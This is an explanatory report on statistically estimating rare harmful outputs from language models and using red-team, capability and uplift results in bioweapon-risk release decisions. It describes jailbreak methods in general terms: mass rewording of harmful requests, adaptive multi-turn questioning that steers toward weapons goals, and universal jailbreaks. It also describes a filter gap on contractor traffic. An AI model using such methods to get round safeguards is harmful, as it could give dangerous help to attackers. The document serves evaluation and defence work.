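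The researchers then had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to disguise them. Rewording often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated failure rate on one question about spreading xenophobia was less than one in a million, but its rate on the most harmful rewording was 19%. This strongly supports the objection, because an attacker could find such a wording by trying a few dozen variations, and a tester who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have learned almost nothing about the risk.

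Importance sampling can also give badly wrong estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested such estimates on models that write code. When the altered model produced few of the original's kinds of failure, the estimates fell far below the true count, or rose far above it because one rare failure had an enormous weight in the estimate. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

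### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A tester who knows the precise failure rate of every prompt in a test still has to estimate the risk from prompts outside it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to use a small sample of prompts to predict the highest failure rate in a large collection of the same kind. They noticed that the highest rate tends to rise in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows.

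The pattern is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts. The failure rate that one prompt in 100 exceeds is one in a million, or 10^−6, and the rate that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds is 10^−4. Making the prompt ten times rarer has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, each further factor of ten does the same:

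| How rare the prompt is | Exponent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One in 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Almost none of the 1,000 tested prompts would have produced a harmful reply in a few attempts, but a collection of 100,000 is forecast to contain a prompt that produces a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts. The actual method transforms the ten highest failure rates in the sample so that their pattern is straight, then fits a line to them.

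Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest failure rate among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole sample instead of its worst prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they reassure the developer. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that overestimates also do harm, since they cause false alarms and can send auditors after the wrong problem.

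Most of these forecasts were for the probability that a model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, because the researchers could calculate that probability directly. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the reply. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. A keyword is a crude sign of useful help, so these results are better evidence about the pattern than about how much a model would help someone build a weapon.

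Forecasting answers part of the objection because it considers the worst prompt, which an attacker wants to find, rather than the average one. But it assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the tested ones, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model's replies. If somebody invents a new kind of jailbreak, a forecast based on earlier prompts could be far too low. It could also be wrong at larger scales, because the researchers checked it on sets of prompts at most 1,000 times larger than the sample, while a popular chatbot receives billions of queries.

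Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their reworded requests and found them reliable, but their check was rather easy. They split the rewordings at random, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to test it. Because each request had 25 rewordings, nearly every request would have appeared in both parts, so the check covered new wordings but hardly any new subjects. A harder check would keep all the rewordings of a request together, so that some requests appeared only in the test.

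*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a lower bound on how many replies a model will give before an unsafe one. This bound is easy to compare with the number of suspicious attempts that leads a developer to ban an account. If an unsafe reply is unlikely in the first 2,000 attempts and the developer usually bans an account after 20 suspicious ones, a single account poses little risk. The ban may come too late if an unsafe reply could appear within ten attempts.

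### Certifying conversations

Forecasting concerns the worst prompt, while statistical certification puts confidence bounds on the chance that a model gives a harmful response at some point in a conversation. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) started with 28 chemical and biological goals and 40 computer-crime goals from HarmBench. For each goal, they assembled 100 less obviously harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. A program then generated random conversations by moving from question to question. In one version, it tended to move closer to the harmful goal after the model answered and further away after a refusal.

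The researchers ran 50 conversations for each combination of goal and way of choosing questions, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the share of such conversations that would produce a catastrophic answer. For the chemical and biological goals, the typical interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.1% to 10.6%, which corresponds to one failure in 50. When the program chose questions at random and sometimes added a jailbreak, the typical interval for DeepSeek-R1 on these goals was 55.4% to 82.1%, which corresponds to 35 failures in 50.

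Fifty conversations are enough to show that DeepSeek-R1 fails often under these conditions, but far too few to show that any model is safe. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.1%. (This is higher than the rule of three would give because a two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% of the error at each end.) To lower it to 0.1%, the researchers would need about 3,700 conversations without a failure for each goal, or more than 100,000 for the 28 chemical and biological goals. Single-prompt tests have the same sample-size problem, but here each trial is a longer and more expensive conversation.

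Certifying each reply and then combining the results doesn't avoid the problem. If a language model is guaranteed to handle each turn safely at least 99% of the time, the guarantee falls to about 90% for a ten-turn conversation (0.99^10) and 37% for 100 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets tighter guarantees by modelling how conversations move between subjects and how the language model's margin of safety changes, but these guarantees depend on how accurate that modelling is.

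The guarantee from Wang and colleagues also covers only conversations their program might generate. Their results don't support treating the adaptive version as an upper limit on what attackers can do, although *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, their plain-language account, presents it as an approximation of the most capable attackers. Against DeepSeek-R1 in chemistry and biology, the adaptive version's typical interval was 21.2% to 48.8%, well below the interval for random questions with occasional jailbreaks. A human attacker could combine adaptation with jailbreaks, write questions outside the set of 100, and try an approach nobody has thought of yet.

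Testers also have to consider how many attempts an attacker gets. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies multi-step AI agents, concludes that a clean result bounds the risk of a whole campaign only if the tester has a model of how each failed attempt sets the attacker back. In the original 520-prompt test, the upper bound of 0.57% applies to one attempt. If the attacker can make 500 independent attempts without penalty, the same result is compatible with a 94% chance of at least one success. A ban after the first suspicious message would keep the upper bound at 0.57%.

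Statistical methods therefore resolve the objection only for attacks that resemble those in the sample. A campaign by skilled people comes closer to a real search because they can try ideas that no existing prompt set contains, and positive controls make it possible to judge how much it proves if they find nothing. A developer that has already run several thousand varied prompts without the model failing would probably learn more from a few independent campaigns than from several thousand more prompts of the same kind.

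## Using test results in a release decision

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it can't help an attacker. Developers test this claim with capability evaluations and uplift trials. If the model might be able to help, the developer has to show that safeguards will block that help, and red-team campaigns test whether they do. After release, the developer can monitor real conversations for signs that either argument was wrong.

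A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, its policy also requires stronger safeguards when the company has not yet established that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold.

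### Why a safeguards argument needs more evidence

A model that can't help with weapons is harmless in this respect whoever uses it, even a thief, but safeguards only work where they are running. A developer that can no longer rule out a dangerous ability therefore has to show that its filters withstand skilled attackers and cover every route to the model, and that its staff will repair a failure before anyone can make much use of it. It also has to justify each exemption for trusted users and stop thieves from copying the model. A 99% refusal rate on a fixed prompt set is some evidence about the filters, but not about repairs, exemptions or protection against theft.

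Developers of open-weight models can hardly rely on safeguards to justify a release, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. If the developers also can't rule out that the model is able to help with catastrophic misuse, their remaining argument is that other available models already give the same help.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic decided to strengthen its safeguards before it knew whether it had to. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need stronger safeguards. The threshold at the time was significant help for people with basic technical training. But the model had improved on some proxies for weapons tasks, and Anthropic expected a later model to come close to the threshold. It therefore planned to launch its next leading model with the stronger protections, called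 AI Safety Level 3, and to learn from running them.

Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on several of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside red-teamers reported that it was qualitatively different from any other model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and said it might remove the protections if further tests were reassuring.

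The case for release then depended on the safeguards. Anthropic added real-time filters, slower monitoring that could catch what the filters missed, and a bounty for jailbreaks. It also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and planned to fix serious ones within days or weeks.

At first, the filters covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks because the experts it consulted thought a model would mostly help with long processes that require repeated conversations. It was not trying to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

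Anthropic's plan for Opus 4 depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker needs help over a long period. A jailbreak that works for a week may not be enough for someone who needs months of help, but repairing it the following week is too late if the attacker needs only one good answer. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single conversation could solve. The objection is stronger for trained attackers than for the beginners Anthropic had in mind, who would probably get stuck many times. Anthropic's assumption was therefore reasonable for Opus 4, but it becomes weaker as models start to help experts.

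The red-team evidence also had a gap, because the bounty participants attacked the new filters before launch on Sonnet 3.7, not Opus 4. They and other red-teamers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic identified fixes. Much of this evidence should carry over to Opus 4 because the filters are separate from the model. But a more capable model might follow disguised requests that its predecessor could not, so the developer should repeat at least some of the attacks on the model it will release.

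### Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its leading models as having reached CB-1, and it had become harder to say whether they had also reached CB-2. In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this "much less clear" than for any earlier model, according to *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter. In September, it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold "with some uncertainty". Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and no improvement on several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

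Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic again concluded that the model was below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the evidence, which came from people using Mythos on difficult projects, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants on the bacteriophage project and 14 of 16 on the rare earths project said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

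The evidence against CB-2 was that no submission so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and that the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

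The participants' answers add little to the graders' estimate, since 15 days of work doesn't fit into 16 hours. The answers also don't show that the participants could never have done the work. The low feasibility scores are more relevant to CB-2, but they are hard to interpret without a comparison. If world-class specialists working without the model also scored 3 out of 10, the task or the grading would be too demanding to show whether a model can replace such people. Anthropic has not announced a model above CB-2 that could serve as a positive control, so a team of top specialists is probably the best substitute.

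Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision and thought such a small improvement was unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold, but wanted to know what higher result would have counted as crossing it. Mowshowitz also doubted that the method would catch a step change in advance, and expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures.

This doubt is well founded, because the judgement rests on weaknesses that users might learn to work around. A model that can't tell a new idea from an old one could become much more useful if a second model checked its ideas, or if an expert discarded the bad ones. Neither would require a new release, so neither would trigger a pre-release test. Anthropic could test for this by giving some teams the best available workarounds and seeing whether their feasibility scores rise. Comparing each model mainly with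 the last one is also risky, because several modest improvements can add up to a large one.

The judgement also depends on very few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* noted that some evaluations of the previous Mythos model may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence.

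A missed step change would matter less if strong safeguards were already in place. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 in response to both thresholds, although the company judged the model had reached only CB-1. The post proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles. This would partly meet Mowshowitz's request, because Anthropic would have to say in advance which results call for which safeguards.

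### From a risk tolerance to a number of prompts

For the safeguards, a developer can calculate how much evidence it needs. Kaur starts with the cost ratio, which is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one needlessly. Releasing is the better choice when the expected cost of release is no higher than the expected cost of delay:

probability unsafe × cost of unsafe release ≤ probability safe × cost of needless delay

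Dividing both sides by the probability that the model is safe and by the cost of an unsafe release gives a limit on the odds that the model is unsafe:

odds of unsafe after the test ≤ 1 / cost ratio

To justify release, a clean test result has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a large enough factor. The minimum factor is the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the harm from an unsafe release to the harm from a needless delay. Suppose an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay and the odds before the test are even. A clean result then has to reduce the odds from 1:1 to 1:100 or lower.

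If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995. The developer needs

ln 0.01 / ln(0.99/0.995) ≈ 914.1,

or 915 prompts without a failure. The table shows how the number changes with the developer's assumptions. Kaur gives the figures for a cost ratio of 100 and even odds, and the others use the same formula.

| Cost ratio | Prior odds of unsafe | Clean prompts needed, 1% against 0.5% | Clean prompts needed, 0.1% against 0.05% |
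|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 9 | 478 | 4,813 |
| 100 | Even | 915 | 9,204 |
| 100 | 9 to 1 | 1,351 | 13,595 |
| 10,000 | Even | 1,829 | 18,407 |

Multiplying the cost of an unsafe release by another 100 only doubles the number of clean prompts needed, while failure rates ten times lower require about ten times as many. If an unsafe model failed on 0.01% of prompts and a safe one on 0.005%, the developer would need 92,097 clean prompts at a cost ratio of 100. By contrast, three independent campaigns without a success would be enough if each had a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one.

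Passing this test doesn't make a model safe in the ordinary sense. In the 1% comparison, the "safe" model still fails once in 200 prompts, which may be far too often for weapons requests. Somebody has to choose the acceptable failure rate as well as the cost ratio.

### Who should set the cost ratio and the prior

The expected cost of an unsafe release is the extra chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage. If a release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, its expected cost is $1 billion. That is 100 times the cost of a needless delay that loses $10 million in sales and research, but only five times the cost of a delay that loses $200 million.

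Nobody knows the extra chance with any precision. In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as Mowshowitz describes it, the company put the chance that a well-resourced group attempts to develop a weapon much worse than COVID-19 at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz cites, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would fit about ten such groups.

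The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and Mowshowitz thinks even the top is too low. These are also estimates of the total risk, whereas the cost ratio should include only the risk added by releasing the model. Still, multiplying the cost ratio by 400 would add only about 1,190 prompts to the 1% comparison, so uncertainty about the damage is a poor reason for not choosing a ratio.

A developer shouldn't choose the ratio alone. Much of the harm from a delay falls on the developer, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on the public, so the developer's estimate is likely to be too low. A government that answers to the public is better placed to set a minimum ratio, though it may also want its country's companies to move quickly. Current practice is far from this. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that companies often define the scope of outside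 tests themselves and have no obligation to act on the findings.

The prior should come from evidence that the clean result doesn't include, such as the failure rates of earlier models with similar safeguards. An independent evaluator could set it before seeing the new results. The developer knows more about its model but will tend to be optimistic after spending months trying to make it safe. If the two disagree, a practical solution based on the table is to use the higher prior and run a few hundred more prompts, or a few thousand at the lower failure rate.

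### What pre-release tests miss

This evidence covers only the system the testers attacked, and people may reach the model in other ways. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. Around 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admitted that many of these firms could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat model.

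The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the filters and the logging of messages they would have flagged, so the monitoring meant to catch failures had no flagged messages to check. The red-team results for Opus 4 may have been accurate for the public product, but they did not apply to this route.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in the other 62, according to a security blogger's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This is fairly reassuring about blatant requests, but Sonnet 5 could easily have missed disguised ones.

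In February 2026, Anthropic nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". It mainly worried that similar gaps might exist, and Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right concern. A simple, regular test would help find them. Staff could take a harmless message that the filters are set to block, send it through every route to the model, including those for contractors and exempted customers, and check that the filter stopped it and the log recorded it.

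Monitoring worked in a case The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026, but only after ChatGPT had answered. Pearl (2026) summarises the Journal's findings in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of users around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It said it notifies them when it considers a threat credible.

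Unlike most published transcripts, these came from real users, and experts checked the answers. But Pearl's summary doesn't include how many similar requests ChatGPT refused or how many of the answers were accurate. The users' intentions are also unclear, since someone researching a novel could ask the same question as someone planning a poisoning.

Even so, such conversations show a developer how people actually ask for dangerous help, which the writers of a prompt set can only guess. OpenAI could replay them against each new model and add them to its prompt sets. It could also measure how many accurate answers each user received before being banned. If the typical user got one, the monitoring was fast enough to stop a long project, but a ban may have come too late for any user who got 50, however well the model had done in its pre-release tests.

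## Reporting a test: what to publish, what to withhold, whom to tell

Outsiders can judge a release decision only if the developer describes the tests behind it. A sentence such as "experts found no serious biological risk" could describe six months of testing or a single afternoon's. The most detailed standard for these descriptions is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2025 with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, a model report earns half a point if it meets a stated minimum and a full point if it adds certain details.

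### What STREAM covers

Before reporting any score, developers describe the attacker they have in mind, the type of weapon and the ability that would worry them, and explain why the test measures that ability. They print a sample question and answer, without the dangerous details, and state which scores would be strong evidence for or against danger. Otherwise, a reader who learns that a model scored 70% on "bioweapons knowledge" can't tell whether the questions concerned textbook facts or laboratory obstacles, or whether 70% is alarming. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score only means that the developer has to test further.

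Under test construction and grading, developers report the number and format of the questions, who wrote and checked the answers, and how the responses were graded. If people did the grading, readers need to know their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If a model did it, readers need to know which model and how its grades compare with those of experts. Without these details, readers can't judge how much grading errors may have affected the score. In another invented example, the experts disagree on 23% of the questions and exclude 7% of the responses after discussion. A careful reader would ask whether the excluded responses were the most sophisticated ones, but wouldn't know to ask if the developer had reported only the final score.

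The elicitation criteria help readers tell whether a low score comes from the model's limited ability, its refusals or poor instructions. Developers report the exact version they tested, which safeguards were on, how hard they tried to get past them, and what instructions, tools and computing limits they used. If they tested an earlier version than they released, they estimate how much the two differ in ability.

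Developers report the model's average score and often its best one, along with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and the results under other conditions. A reader who has only the average can't tell whether a two-point gap between models is due to chance. For the human baseline, developers report how many people took the same test, what they knew, how much time they had, and how the organisers motivated them. Unmotivated experts would score below their ability, making the model look more dangerous than it is. Without a baseline, the reader can't tell whether a score is high, and scores from earlier models are only a partial substitute.

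STREAM's invented examples also show how much test conditions can matter. One model averages 47.3% with standard settings and 63.7% with extra software, more computing resources and the best of five answers. The experts average 62%. The developer could truthfully report either that the model scored well below the experts or that it scored slightly above them, so readers need both results.

The last group, interpretation, covers the step from scores to a decision. Developers state their conclusion about risk, what evidence would have changed it, and whether they registered that in advance. They also describe any disagreements among the people who assessed the results and how long those people had before launch. Finally, they predict how much the model might improve as users find better ways to use it over the next three to six months, or one to two years for open-weight models. Without this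 information, a reader can't tell whether the developer followed the evidence or chose an interpretation that suited the launch date.

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test. A developer could score well by fully describing a badly designed test, so a high score doesn't mean that the test was good or that the model is safe. Each criterion carries equal points, although leaving out the elicitation details can make a result meaningless and leaving out how the developer recruited its graders rarely does. Version 1 covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Much of it would also improve reports on campaigns and human trials, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for either.

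### How three model reports scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They chose these companies partly because their reports were among the most detailed, so the results probably overstate how well the industry reports its tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

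Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave confidence intervals but no expert scores, and the other two did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Google's own report showed only that Gemini had improved on earlier Gemini models. But the virology comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test.

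Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues compared, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and none of the reports met the other seven. No report printed a sample question or fully described elicitation. Anthropic's report, for example, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a procedure.

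Safety concerns could explain some of these omissions, since a sample question might reveal something dangerous and elicitation details might help an attacker. But they can't explain why a report would leave out the number of questions or the experts' scores on a published benchmark. Reed and colleagues think developers could add many such details by summarising the benchmark's original paper. STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in that paper, which is strict but saves readers from gathering the evidence themselves.

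The scoring involved judgement. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, though only one did the initial scoring for Gemini. Reed and colleagues then invited the companies to object to the scores. The researchers also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. For instance, OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra gives expert thresholds for its main biology tests, though it omits the hours its outside jailbreakers worked.

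### Reporting campaigns and null results

STREAM does not cover the case where testers attack a model and find nothing. Kaur proposes a 22-entry template for such null results, which testers complete separately for each type of harm. The most important entries are the unit of a trial (a prompt or a whole campaign), the exact number of trials and failures, the upper bound on the failure rate, and how often the same method succeeds against a model known to be dangerous. Testers also state how closely related their prompts were, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, and the strongest claim the result supports.

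Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how related the trials were to one another. These omissions are hard to excuse because the developers must have had the counts when they wrote the documents.

Other entries take more work. Kaur describes the template as mostly a matter of reporting, but measuring success against safe models or new families of attack requires more tests. Adjusting for related prompts also requires some care, because Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the usual formula for the upper bound. For the 520 related prompts in the earlier example, that shortcut gives about 1.1%, while a beta-binomial model, which represents the clustering directly, gives about 0.8%. A small team could reasonably report the exact counts and the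 simple bound, describe the families and leave the modelling to others.

The template has no entries for the testers' skills, hours, access or stopping rule. A report on a campaign should add all four.

Suppose a model report contains this sentence: "Extensive red-teaming by biosecurity experts did not identify significant risks." An adequate version, with invented details, might read:

> Between 3 and 14 August, five pairs of testers attacked the release version with all safeguards on. Each pair consisted of an outside biologist and an experienced jailbreaker, who worked for 40 hours without sharing notes with other pairs. They tried to get the model to give correct help to a biology graduate growing a known pathogen. No pair got usable answers to more than two of the 12 dangerous requests. The company had set the threshold for failure at eight before the test. Given the same time, four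 of the five pairs broke an older model with a known weakness. These results are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% for pairs like these, and do not cover attackers with more time.

The company may find the 45% embarrassing, but it follows from running only five trials (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). Unlike the vague sentence, the longer version also lets readers see that the positive control is the weakest part of the evidence. Four successes out of five suggest a detection rate of 80%, but are compatible with one as low as 34%. Suppose such pairs also succeed against 10% of safe models. Five failures would then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about 1,800 if the detection rate is 80%, but only about five if it is 34%.

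### Deciding what to withhold

A test report can do harm by revealing dangerous information, such as a working jailbreak, or by alerting attackers to a possibility they had not considered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information about biological tests into three tiers to account for these hazards.

| Who may see it | What it includes |
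|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, testers' expertise, harmless sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted researchers, government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and how testers enhanced the model |
| Those responsible for the model's safety, sometimes including government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets |

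Information can move between tiers. The forum suggests sharing a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset period such as 12 months.

These tiers mostly fit with STREAM, except on elicitation. STREAM calls for the public report to include the instructions, tools and computing limits. The forum would share the details of enhancements only with trusted experts, though it acknowledges that many experts would publish them. A compromise in its footnotes is to publish the hours spent and the general techniques but not the specifics. That would be enough for most readers to judge whether the effort was serious.

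A harder problem is that the right tier can depend on the result. The forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, since the details should then be less hazardous and outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is sensible for any single test, but over many tests the public record would come to contain detailed accounts of reassuring results and only short notices of alarming ones. Developers can reduce this bias by deciding before the test which figures they will publish regardless of the result, and giving that list to an outside body.

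The forum's advice on naming models is also hard to apply. It recommends naming a model that is already public, so that security experts can help fix the problem, but advises against naming one with an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. Many of the most important findings will involve models that fit both descriptions. The tester can usually wait for a closed model to be repaired and then name it. Waiting achieves little with an open-weight model, so the tester should warn governments and companies that sell synthetic DNA before deciding how much to publish.

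### Vouching for what readers can't see

Readers have little reason to trust a conclusion based on withheld evidence unless someone independent has examined that evidence. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers omit sensitive details without losing points if the developers share those details with an outside party, such as a government institute, and publish that party's statement about them.

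METR has published statements of this kind about a different risk, AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR explains that it had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of Anthropic's report, and tries to mark each conclusion that depends on private evidence. A similar statement about a biological test should say what the outside party saw, whether the missing material would change a reader's view of the risk, and who paid for the work.

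An attestation shows only that one outside party was satisfied. A sceptical reader may not be convinced if the developer chose that party and can end its access. Unlike publication, an attestation also doesn't give people whom nobody thought to ask a chance to find mistakes.

There is a strong case for withholding material that is itself dangerous. A published jailbreak or laboratory procedure can't be recalled, and a mistake could do enormous harm. Publishing a whole test set also spoils it, since future models may train on the answers. Canada's AI safety institute accepts this case but argues for as much transparency as possible. According to a summary by UK AISI, its British counterpart, the Canadian institute wants evaluators to state their purpose and methods clearly but withhold hazardous datasets and insights into jailbreaks.

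The case for scrutiny is that companies can mislead the public when nobody can check their safety claims. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Selective wording can also mislead without fraud. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public report in which Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had read the private version, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A developer could similarly describe a biology score one point under a threshold as "below the threshold".

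Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be legitimate, but a rival's interest in a detail is a much weaker reason to hide it from the public than an attacker's interest. Developers should therefore label each redaction with its reason.

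On balance, developers should withhold the content of dangerous questions and answers but publish the measurements. The number of prompts, the graders' error rates, the testers' hours and the confidence intervals are almost useless to an attacker but are most of what a reader needs. Some figures could help an attacker, such as one showing that a particular public model answers nearly every weapons request, but developers can usually publish these safely once the model has been fixed.

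### Outside testers' right to publish

An outside tester adds little credibility if the developer can edit or suppress the findings. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, addresses this in a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it follows the standard by choosing its own methods and writing its own conclusions. It also discloses its funding, which never depends on the results, and states publicly if it had too little access to judge a risk. Developers can read a report before publication and identify confidential business information, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

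SecureBio also keeps some tasks entirely private, to detect whether developers have trained on the rest, and gives developers only overall results so that they can't work on individual questions. These practices go beyond AEF-1. The standard is voluntary, so a reader should check whether a tester has adopted it.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. This matters for weapons testing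 because SecureBio is the biosecurity specialist among them.

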